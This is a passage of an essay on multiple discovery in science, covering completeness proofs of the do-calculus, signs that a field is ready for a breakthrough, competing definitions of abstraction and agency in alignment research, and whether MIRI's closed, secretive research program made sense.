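Two pairs of researchers proved in 2006 that the do-calculus is complete. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta's proof, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, also gives a procedure for finding an effect, and uses only the second and third rules along with ordinary probability. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl found an algorithm that calculates an effect whenever this is possible, and used it to prove completeness. In a second paper that year, *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, they extended the result to effects within a subgroup, such as patients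 with a particular test result, and acknowledged that Huang and Valtorta had also proved the original result.

Because the rules are complete, if no sequence of them can derive an effect, no other method can calculate it without added assumptions. This confirms that in the drug example without a record of severity, the range of 29% to 79% reflects missing information rather than a lack of ingenuity.

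The two pairs wrote separate proofs, but both started from Pearl's rules and cited earlier work by Jin Tian on calculating effects, some of it written with Pearl. Huang and Valtorta also cited a 2006 paper by Shpitser and Pearl. Similarly, the three proofs of the theorem about Moufang loops all relied on one earlier classification.

### How much was a multiple discovery

The four questions separate the rule for setting a variable from the results that came after it.

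| Result | Same statement? | Equally general? | Equally well justified? | Independent and close in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for setting a variable | Yes, where all three versions apply | Not quite; each covers some cases more directly | Yes, but from different assumptions | Robins and Spirtes's group apparently independent, five to seven years apart; Pearl knew the work of Spirtes's group |
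| Back-door criterion | Equivalent | Yes | Yes | Same year, but the groups were in contact |
| Do-calculus | No second discoverer known | – | – | – |
| Completeness of the do-calculus | Yes | Yes, for the original result | Yes | Same year, from shared earlier work |

The agreement between Robins and Spirtes's group is the best evidence that the rule captures what it means to set a variable. Robins started from imagined outcomes for individual patients and Spirtes's group from probabilities on a graph, so a mistake caused by one method is unlikely to appear in the other. Pearl's agreement adds less evidence, for the same reason that the two Princeton definitions of computability were weaker evidence than Turing's.

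Without Robins, the field would probably still have had a special case of the rule by 1991 and the general rule by 1993. Without Spirtes's group, Robins's formula would still have been in print, though researchers who used graphs might have taken longer to notice it. The delay without Pearl is harder to estimate. The rule would have come no later, but Spirtes's group relied on his work on conditional independence for other parts of their theory, and nobody has produced an independent version of the do-calculus.

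The completeness proofs do not show that someone else would soon have invented the do-calculus, because both pairs of researchers already had its rules. Pearl had also stated exactly what remained to be proved. Even so, nobody proved it for eleven years, and then two pairs did so at nearly the same time.

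## How to tell whether a field is ready for a conceptual breakthrough

The two completeness proofs of 2006 are good evidence that the field was ready for them. When two groups make the same discovery separately within a year, the knowledge it required was probably common. But this evidence arrives only with the breakthrough, so it could not have helped anyone in 2000 judge whether a proof was close.

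A made-up example shows that the evidence is strong when it appears, but that its absence proves little. Suppose a field has a 50% chance of being ready and has ten contenders, meaning people with the ability to make the discovery who are working close enough to it. Each contender has a 10% chance of making the discovery in a given year if the field is ready, and a 1% chance if it isn't, because a rare person might supply the missing knowledge alone.

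| Successes in the year | Probability in a ready field | Probability in an unready field | Chance that the field was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| One | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.4% | 98% |

Two successes make it almost certain that the field is ready. If ten contenders go a year without a success, there is still a 28% chance that it is ready. With only one contender, the chance would be 48%, barely lower than before. A lack of results is therefore weak evidence against readiness unless many able people are working on the problem.

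### How long the four fields had been ready

An observer who can't wait for a multiple discovery could check whether the field already has the knowledge the breakthrough needs. In the four cases, this knowledge seems to have been complete for 5 to 12 years before the breakthrough.

| Case | Last prerequisite | Breakthrough | Gap | Partial results in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information theory | Pulse code modulation, 1937 | Shannon's theory, 1948 | 11 years | Raabe's sampling rule (1939), Turing's measure of information (by 1940) |
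| Computability | Gödel's coding of formulas as numbers, 1931 | Church, Turing and Post, 1936 | 5 years | Lambda-definability (1932–33), general recursive functions (1934) |
| Algorithmic complexity | Shannon's theory, 1948 | Solomonoff's report, 1960 | 12 years | McCarthy's idea of predicting a sequence from a machine that prints it (1956) |
| Causal graphs | Theory connecting graphs with probabilities, 1984 | General rule for setting a variable on a graph, 1993 | 9 years | Robins's formula (1986), a special case of the graph rule (1991) |

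These gaps depend on which prerequisite we count as the last, and earlier choices are easy to defend. Tuller used only mathematics that engineers had in the 1920s, so we could start from Hartley's 1928 paper. Post got most of the way to computability from *Principia Mathematica*, finished in 1913. Someone could perhaps have defined the shortest program using only Turing's universal machine of 1936. Robins did without graphs, so the practice of wiping out equations, introduced in 1960, might have been enough. From these dates, the gaps are 20, 23, 24 and 33 years, respectively.

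Contemporaries would also have had trouble recognizing some of the prerequisites. Before about 1910, a telephone signal that traveled too far became inaudible. Vacuum-tube amplifiers could restore it, but they also amplified the noise. After Harold Black patented the feedback principle in 1927, engineers could amplify signals hundreds or thousands of times, and noise became a limiting factor. Lundheim thinks researchers in the 1920s knew about noise but saw it as one of many practical imperfections, which they ignored when looking for fundamental limits.

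Expert opinion would not have helped much. In 1922 the engineer John Carson showed that frequency modulation needs a wider band than its supporters hoped, and dismissed the idea that it would resist noise. Most researchers accepted both conclusions. Armstrong, one of the few who kept working on it, later proved Carson wrong about noise. Engineers surveyed in 1925 would therefore have dismissed frequency modulation, one of the two inventions that later led people to the capacity formula.

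Brian Potter, who counted rivals to major inventions, also had the AI model Claude estimate when people could first have made each of 166 inventions. According to his *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted on the website (Roughly) Daily, more than half were made within ten years of becoming straightforward, and 90% within 50 years. Counting from the earliest date when each was plausible, only 64% appeared within 50 years, and 18% took more than a century. Waits were shorter for later inventions. Of the 60 made after 1900, 75% came within ten years of becoming straightforward.

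Potter treats these dates as an AI's best guesses, and the difference between his two standards resembles the uncertainty about prerequisites in the four cases. He also found that the missing piece was usually technology, such as a light enough engine for the airplane, and much less often science. The figures are therefore a doubtful guide to conceptual work, where the last step may require no new equipment. He started from the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

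### Four possible signs

An observer could look for outward signs that a breakthrough is near, rather than list its prerequisites. Four signs seem plausible: a sharply posed problem, practitioners who keep running into a limit, mathematics that suits the problem, and partial formulas from separate groups.

| Sign, before the breakthrough | Information theory | Computability | Algorithmic complexity | Causal graphs |
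|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply posed problem | Partly; Hartley wanted to compare the capacities of systems | Yes, Hilbert's decision problem | No, each discoverer had a different problem | Partly; Haavelmo asked how to predict the effect of a policy |
| Practitioners hitting a limit | Yes, noise | No | Hardly | Yes, treatments that change over time |
| Suitable mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
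| Partial formulas from separate groups | Yes, from the 1920s | Not in print | No | Yes, from the 1920s |

Suitable mathematics is the only sign that clearly appears in all four cases. It is also the least informative, because the same mathematics was available for many problems that nobody solved. Its absence might suggest that a field isn't ready, but discoverers sometimes create the mathematics they need, as Church did with the lambda calculus.

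Researchers can tell when they have solved a sharply posed problem, which helped Church and Turing. But a sharply posed problem is a poor guide to when a breakthrough will come. Hilbert's problem stayed open for eight years after he and Ackermann stated it in 1928, Pearl's question about completeness for eleven, and the conjecture that Egorychev and Falikman proved for more than fifty. Shannon's coding theorem solved a problem that nobody had posed.

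Partial formulas from separate groups seem the most promising sign, since they are an early form of multiple discovery, but they can appear decades before the breakthrough. In the 1920s, Nyquist in the United States and Karl Küpfmüller in Germany independently found how bandwidth limits the speed of signaling, but a general theory took over twenty more years. Wright's diagrams and Neyman's notation came sixty years or more before Robins's formula. In algorithmic complexity, the sign never appeared, because Solomonoff's first report already contained the main idea.

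An observer who required a clear "yes" for all four signs would have predicted none of the breakthroughs, while one who accepted any two would have expected information theory by 1928. All four fields eventually succeeded, so these cases cannot show how often the same signs appear in fields that don't.

### Early ideas and definitions that never settle

Sometimes the knowledge is available and somebody makes the discovery, but it has little effect at the time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 after counting traits in thousands of pea plants. Few biologists noticed until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within months of one another. Wright's path diagrams drew criticism in the 1920s, and Post did not publish his early work on computability.

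These cases show that a field can be ready to make a discovery before it is ready to use it. Mendel needed little more than a garden and arithmetic, so biology was ready for someone to find his laws. But biologists had not yet worked out how chromosomes behave when cells divide, so they knew of no mechanism that could explain his ratios. Someone surveying the field in 1890 might have concluded that the study of heredity still needed its breakthrough, even though Mendel's paper had been in libraries for 24 years.

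The opposite failure occurs when a field produces several good definitions and never settles on one. Information theorists have at least three exact definitions of what two correlated observations have in common. Suppose Alice sees a fair coin toss and Bob sees a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* calculates how much their observations share under each definition.

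| Definition | What it measures | Bob's copy always right | Bob's copy wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Péter Gács and János Körner, 1973 | What both can work out with certainty, each from their own observation | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information (Shannon) | How much one observation reduces uncertainty about the other | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Aaron Wyner, 1975 | The least information that fully explains why the observations are correlated | 1 bit | 0.873 bits |

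The Gács–Körner answer drops to zero because either value of one observation can now occur with either value of the other. If Alice sees 0, Bob might have 0 or 1, so any answer of his that is certain to match hers must be the same for both of his values. They can therefore be sure to agree only on an answer they could have given without looking. Wyner's answer is higher than the mutual information because a full explanation needs a hidden bit, of which each observation is a copy with about a 5% chance of error, and this bit contains some information that neither observation reveals.

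All three definitions agree when there is no noise, but they differ when there is any. Proofs showed that every serious definition of computability picked out the same functions, whereas the proofs here show that "what they share" covers several different quantities. This is some progress, since engineers can choose the quantity that suits their problem, but it did not produce one accepted concept. According to *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015), similar ideas of common information had appeared independently in at least four early works, including one by Shannon and the one by Gács and Körner, and still lacked a unified treatment. Partial formulas from separate groups can therefore exist for decades without leading to a breakthrough.

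### Abstraction: three related definitions

The same mathematics has returned in alignment research, where one central problem is whether an AI's concepts will correspond to human ones. If they don't, people cannot reliably translate what the system has learned into terms they understand. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation. A latent is a variable that a model uses but nobody observes directly. It is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

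- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, the observations contain no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent.

Temperature is their standard example. Any sizable region of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one.

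Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and the latents in each of their models fully explain the correlation between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural, meaning that she can also calculate it from each observation separately. Bob's latent must capture everything the two observations share, so it determines anything that can be calculated from each of them separately. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent, so Alice has a guarantee only if she can calculate hers from each one.

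Wyner used the mediation condition, and Gács and Körner used redundancy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that an exact natural latent therefore exists only when Wyner's quantity equals Gács and Körner's, which even 1% noise prevents in the coin example. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this with a version of their theorem that tolerates small errors, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how small those errors can be. If Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times, the bias explains everything their results have in common. But adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her another half a bit of information about the bias however many times she has rolled.

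Wentworth and Lorell cite neither of the 1970s papers, so they may have reached these conditions independently. If so, this is a rediscovery after fifty years, like the theorem about groups in Jordan's treatise. The mathematics had been available all along, but now someone wanted to compare the concepts of two minds.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from a different problem, how to organize information so that it is easy to use. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

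Suppose fluid mechanics takes 100 pages, population dynamics takes 80, and both also need the same 50 pages on differential equations. If everything is in one notebook, a clerk must fetch all 230 pages for either subject. If each subject has its own self-contained notebook, the clerk fetches 150 pages for fluid mechanics or 130 for population dynamics, but 280 for both, because the pages on differential equations appear twice. Putting differential equations in a separate notebook reduces the total for both to 230 and leaves the others at 150 and 130, the fewest possible in each case. Eisenstat proved that any two systems close to this ideal must contain roughly corresponding parts, so two people who organize the same information well will arrive at similar concepts.

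Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, proved that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation. A condensation always yields a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be determined from all but one of the observations. It yields the usual kind only if nearly all the information shared by any of the observations is shared by all of them. They also showed that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Condensation is therefore the more general of the two concepts.

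Computational mechanics, which physicists began to develop in the 1980s, provides a third definition. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) explains that two possible pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about its future. A causal state always satisfies mediation, and the past always determines it, but the future may not. The definitions imply that if an exact natural latent exists between the past and the future, it contains the same information as the causal state. Otherwise the two definitions give different results. In the coin example, Alice's two values lead to different predictions about Bob's, so the causal state is her whole observation, and 1 bit becomes a fourth answer alongside the three above.

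These theories agree in the ideal case but differ when there is noise, much as Tuller's formula matches Shannon's only for strong signals. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if the researchers were in contact. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's 2025 survey of AI safety research, lists Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat under one agenda, with the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Eisenstat's paper also discusses natural latents, so his case is closer to that of Pearl and Spirtes's group than to that of Turing and Church, who worked independently.

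Wentworth and Eisenstat had different aims. Demski reports that Eisenstat found Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world, yet Eisenstat's own mathematics also leads to essentially one correct set of concepts. This result is better evidence than it would be if Eisenstat had expected it. However, *Condensation and relevance* notes that both theories assume the agents already agree on some observations. A mistake in that assumption would affect both theories.

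### Goals and agency: rival definitions

Work on goals has produced less agreement. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is pursuing that goal. By this measure, a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the cheese is more goal-directed than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. The same behavior may fit the goals of eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese or avoiding hunger. With two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

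The objection about computation is weaker, because algorithmic complexity is a successful definition even though nobody can compute it in general. The objection about overlapping goals is more serious. Experimenters could separate some of these goals by changing the cheese or the maze, but they could always describe the goal more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard find the same problem in methods that look for goals inside a neural network. The field seems to lack a result like the invariance theorem, which would show that the choice among reasonable descriptions hardly matters.

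Definitions of agency have different starting points. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that takes a goal and a history and chooses an action, with a limit on how often it fails. With a permitted failure rate of 10% and a maximum goal depth of 5, the agent must achieve every goal up to that depth at least 90% as often as a perfect agent would. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a looser description in four parts, including goals and memory, and leaves a rigorous formal model to future research. The first definition takes the goal as given, while MacDermott's measure is meant to infer it from behavior, so a proof that the two are equivalent would first need to connect these two approaches.

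### Is alignment ready?

Someone who thinks the field is not ready can point to the limitations of its best theories. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) writes that he has defined one of his main conditions differently in different places and that the current version involves somewhat arbitrary choices. His worked example uses sums of biased dice rolls, and he would like less artificial examples. He expects the condition to be too strict for many natural cases, such as a visual scene in which a tree and its branches overlap in scale. Demski adds that condensation ignores how much computation is needed. A reader who replied to Demski was pessimistic about mathematical theories of alignment in general, saying they tend to be too broad to prove much without questionable assumptions.

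Some successful theories once had some of these faults. Shannon also ignored how much computation was required, and Kolmogorov's first definition of complexity came with few applications. Unsettled definitions are a better reason for doubt, though Church, Kleene and Gödel were still arguing over theirs two years before the breakthrough.

The case for readiness is that the materials exist and few people have tried to combine them. Wentworth and Lorell say their conditions offer "any mathematical foothold at all" on such problems, and Demski sees plenty of easy research still to do on condensation. Other parts of alignment have problems defined precisely enough to allow negative results. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies how to get an AI to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe, and uses causal diagrams to specify which variables those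 are. In the neighboring field of causal modeling, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives a general definition of when a simple model correctly summarizes a detailed one, and proves that this definition reproduces a more specific one for causal graphs. Because so few people work on abstraction, the lack of a finished theory is only weak evidence that one is out of reach.

Abstraction looks closer to ready than goals or agency, because researchers have begun to prove theorems relating its rival definitions. That does not tell us how long a breakthrough will take. The general rule for causal graphs came two years after a special case, but the general theory of communication came some twenty years after the first compatible formulas. Work on abstraction in 2026 could be at either stage, and it may be hard to tell which, since the engineers of the 1920s did not know they were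 missing the idea that noise sets a fundamental limit.

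## What multiple discovery implies for small, closed alignment teams

Researchers must decide how to organize the search for a breakthrough even when they cannot tell how close it is. MIRI bet on a small, closed team, explained its reasons at length and later published its own assessment of how the program went. The program is therefore a useful test of what multiple discovery implies for such teams.

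### MIRI's closed program

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new basis for AI, one as widely useful as gradient descent but whose workings people could follow from the start. Gradient descent, which developers use to train modern systems, adjusts a vast set of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

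Soares thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take up too much of MIRI's limited time. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, because they could have an idea first and work out later whether it was safe to publish. Soares added that early work on a new subject has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating their ideas into other people's language. In the discussion *On MIRI's new research directions*, one reader found the policy sensible simply because it would help people focus.

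Soares's main historical example was Michael Faraday, whose laboratory notes contained hundreds of pages of intuitions about electricity and magnetism that he could not express mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could safely ignore the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought MIRI's results were still at the same stage as Faraday's notes. But the example also counts against keeping research private, because Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his work private, someone on his own staff would have had to find them.

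Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors, and it would do less to speed up other people's work. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing others down. Overall, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's cofounder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI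 ranked policy and public communication above research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said this was because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time.

This failure is weak evidence that secrecy was a mistake. Most attempts on very hard problems fail, whether or not the researchers publish, and MIRI did not name secrecy as a cause. But secrecy makes the failure harder to learn from. Outsiders cannot examine the unpublished results to see which of Soares's three explanations is right, or continue work on any part that still looks promising.

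MIRI also published some of its work in this period. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. MIRI considered these its most interesting public work of the year, though it warned that its public work was not representative of the rest. Because these theories are public, anyone can test, extend or reject them. Gillen and Chiang were able to prove how condensation relates to natural latents because both of those theories were public too.

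### The case against closed teams

Someone who accepts the multiple-discovery account might argue against a team like MIRI's as follows:

1. Breakthroughs are usually multiples.
2. Without the closed team, somebody else would therefore make the same discovery soon afterwards, so the team adds little.
3. If the closed team succeeds and keeps its result private, others must wait until an outsider repeats the work, so secrecy only causes delay.

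Only 2 to 3% of ordinary research results seem to have a second discoverer, although the rate was 38% for the major inventions that Potter checked. It is therefore too strong to say that discoveries usually have more than one discoverer. The four formalizations included both multiple discoveries and ones that apparently had a single discoverer.

It is also unclear whether an alignment breakthrough would have several discoverers. Clancy expects important ideas to have several only if people can see beforehand that they will be important. Soares wrote that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it was excited about its theoretical results. If he was right, few outsiders were trying to find the same things.

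### How many contenders there are

Whether one team adds much depends on how many other contenders there are. Suppose each contender has roughly a 5% chance of making a discovery each year, and so would take 20 years on average working alone. If *n* contenders work independently at this rate, the average wait for the discovery is 20/*n* years.

| Contenders | Average wait | Average wait with one fewer | Difference |
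|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 2.2 years | 0.2 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 20 years | Nobody makes the discovery | – |

Losing one team delays the field by a year when five teams are working on a problem, but by ten years when only two are. So the argument that a closed team adds little holds for crowded problems but not for neglected ones.

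Few people may be working on alignment's most basic questions. A reader who replied to MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack on the whole problem, and thought that many of them shared similar assumptions. If this one person's impression is right, even fewer work on any particular definition. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. Lorentz and Poincaré kept this assumption even after Einstein published.

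Shared assumptions make a field less robust than the number of contenders suggests. Suppose all five contenders use the same approach, and there is a 30% chance that it can never work. If it can work, they are almost certain to make the discovery within 20 years, so their overall chance is about 70%. A sixth contender with the same approach would raise this by only 0.3 percentage points. If the sixth instead used an unrelated approach, also with a 30% chance that it can never work, the overall chance would rise to 83%.

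This is probably the best argument for MIRI's program. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent when most of the field was building on it, so it may have added more than a conventional team of the same size would have. The argument supports pursuing an unusual approach, but not keeping the results private. In 2020 MIRI considered housing a wider range of approaches, with some exchange of ideas between them.

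### What secrecy delays

History supports the claim that secrecy causes delay, but the length of the delay varies enormously. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to send each other coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977, and people around the world used their version to secure communications. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, so its four-year lead did not help outsiders, who had to make the discovery again.

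The delay can also be much longer. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microbes in the 1670s, kept his best lens-making methods secret. Many years passed before microscopes as powerful as his became generally available.

If a closed team in the five-contender example makes the discovery first and never releases it, the other four will still need five more years on average. With only one other contender, the average wait would be 20 years. Both the team's contribution and the harm from its secrecy shrink as the number of contenders grows, so it is inconsistent to argue that a closed team adds very little but its secrecy does great harm.

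Soares's strongest reason for secrecy was that some delays might be desirable. He thought MIRI's results might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to make errors visible but does not make computers faster. Such results would be safe to publish. But the results might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to inventing image classifiers even though nobody needs it to run one. In that case, an insight into how to control AI might help others build more powerful AI before anyone could control it. Soares thought it could take years to tell which kind of results MIRI had, so he favored waiting.

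This is a serious reason, and the historical cases don't count against it, because publishing Shannon's or Turing's results earlier would not have endangered anyone in the same way. But the contender calculation shows that secrecy can provide only limited protection. If 50 outside groups each have a 5% yearly chance of finding a dangerous result, withholding it delays its discovery by about five months. An insight that would obviously make AI more powerful is likely to attract this kind of competition. Secrecy protects best against dangers that few people have noticed, but these are also the hardest for the team to recognize. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to find it independently.

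The argument about danger also applies to only some results. A team could publish theorems that only compare definitions, while withholding anything that suggests how to build a better AI system. MIRI's policy allowed this, but it made secrecy the default, so someone had to argue for each release.

### Criticism and uptake

A closed team can catch some of its own mistakes, as Church's students did, but it can't easily detect an assumption that all its members share. It also gives up the kind of outside confirmation that Turing's work gave the Princeton definitions.

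Working in a closed team also delays uptake, which was slow even for Solomonoff, who published his work. Others can't start taking up a closed team's ideas until it releases them. If AI developers then have only a few years to use a new theory, slow uptake could matter as much as slow discovery. MIRI reasonably expected its ideas to become simpler with time and so easier to pass on, but outsiders often do the simplifying, as Maxwell did for Faraday.

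### Do small teams have an advantage?

Evidence that small teams make better discoveries is not evidence for secrecy, because small teams aren't necessarily insular. Solomonoff's group at the Zator Company wasn't, while the much larger community of Soviet mathematicians partly was during the Cold War.

The best-known study of this question is by Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which they later published in *Nature* in 2019. Using more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, they measured whether later work tended to replace its predecessors or build on them. Their disruption index for a paper is

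D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite this paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 40 cite it along with its references, and 100 cite only the references, D is (60 − 40)/200, or 0.1. A score near 1 suggests that the paper displaced earlier work, and a score near −1 suggests that it developed earlier work.

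Wu and colleagues found that larger teams wrote less disruptive papers. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but was 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. About two-thirds of the overall effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for differences in subject. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and their papers took longer to attract attention. If the finding is right, small teams produce more original work but have more trouble getting others to take it up, and secrecy would add to that trouble.

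Critics have focused on the index. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to share at least one of them. If each later paper has a 5% chance of citing any particular reference, 23% of later papers will cite at least one of 5 references, and 79% will cite at least one of 30. This lowers the index even though the contribution is the same. After correcting for changes in citation practice, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) found that disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25.

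Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested the claim under every combination of statistical choices they considered plausible. They confirmed that larger teams had lower disruption scores, but the effect was so small that they questioned its practical importance. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original finding. They argued that counting citations for only five years can hide the advantage of small teams, whose influence may take a decade or more to appear.

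The dispute intensified in October 2026, when Huang and Xie published *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly removed references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption then increased with team size. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. It separated Nobel Prize-winning papers from ordinary ones better than the old index did, and it also gave large teams higher scores.

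Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the new index misclassifies developmental work as disruptive. The comparison between a new paper and one of its references can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the new paper also cite that reference. This is impossible for references with few citations, and most reference lists contain many of them. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 scored negative on the old index, and 106 of those scored positive on the new one. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists, they found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work.

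These findings are partly compatible, since large teams could have a higher average score and still produce more papers at the bottom of the scale. But if the direction of the effect depends this much on how researchers measure it, team size is a poor basis for deciding how to organize alignment research. The studies also all used published work, so they cannot show how original a small team would be if it stopped publishing.

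### What happens when researchers are cut off

Wars are better evidence about isolation because they have cut off whole scientific communities. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, and international conferences stopped or excluded one side. The share of citations that went to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to prewar research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not heard of the newer work, rather than refusing to cite it.

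Scientists on the two sides then began to study different topics, judging by the titles of their papers. Those who had depended on leading research from the other side also became less productive. American biochemists had relied heavily on such research, while American biologists had not. The biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. Scientists in the affected fields also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half.

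This evidence weakens the lone-genius case for seclusion, because it suggests that isolation harms the best researchers most. But the war cut scientists off in both directions, while MIRI's researchers could still read everything others published. They lost comments on their own work and the progress that others might have built on it. The size of the war's effect therefore probably overstates what MIRI lost.

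The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Clancy describes research by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on what American mathematicians learned after the Soviet Union collapsed. Persi Diaconis, at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked the Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

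This counts against the view that somebody nearby will soon repeat any useful discovery. It also suggests that isolation can help, since the Soviet mathematicians might have developed fewer methods of their own if they had followed American research trends. But Diaconis could use those methods only after contact resumed. A team that wants the same benefit could work apart for a few years and then publish, which is less restrictive than keeping results private by default.

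### Should researchers imitate the authors of singletons?

Wentworth advises researchers who want to have a large effect to study singletons, the discoveries nobody else was close to making, instead of multiples. Making a discovery first changes little if someone else would soon have made it anyway.

Some readers objected that it is hard to know whether a discovery was a singleton. The most convincing examples are discoveries neglected for decades, such as Mendel's laws, but a neglected discovery has little effect. A discovery that people accepted quickly may be a forestalled multiple, which others would have made if it had not already been published.

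Another reader pointed out that even a small head start can be valuable. If each major discovery depends on the one before, making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. A researcher could therefore have a large effect by making a discovery that others would have made anyway.

The value of Wentworth's advice depends on how much time is left. A researcher could join five contenders on a popular problem, where each has the same 5% yearly chance of success as before, or work alone on an equally important problem that nobody else is studying, with a 1% yearly chance. The table shows how much each choice raises the probability that someone solves the chosen problem before a deadline.

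| Deadline | Joining the five contenders | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.6 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| 9 years | 3.8 percentage points | 8.6 percentage points |
| 20 years | 0.4 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

If human-level AI is 20 years away, the popular problem will almost certainly be solved anyway, so the neglected one is the better choice. If it is three years away, an extra contender on the popular problem does more good. When MIRI polled its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate was nine years. Anyone who now expects human-level AI much sooner than that has less reason to follow Wentworth's advice.

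The calculation assumes that the neglected problem is important and that a lone researcher has some chance of solving it. Many problems are neglected because they are hopeless or trivial, and a list of famous singletons leaves out the attempts that failed. The advice also doesn't support secrecy, because if a researcher withholds a discovery that nobody else is likely to make, the field will probably go without it.

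### Sparse autoencoders, a multiple within alignment

Alignment research has already produced cases of multiple discovery. One concerns how to read what a neural network has learned. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the neurons' activity into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning.

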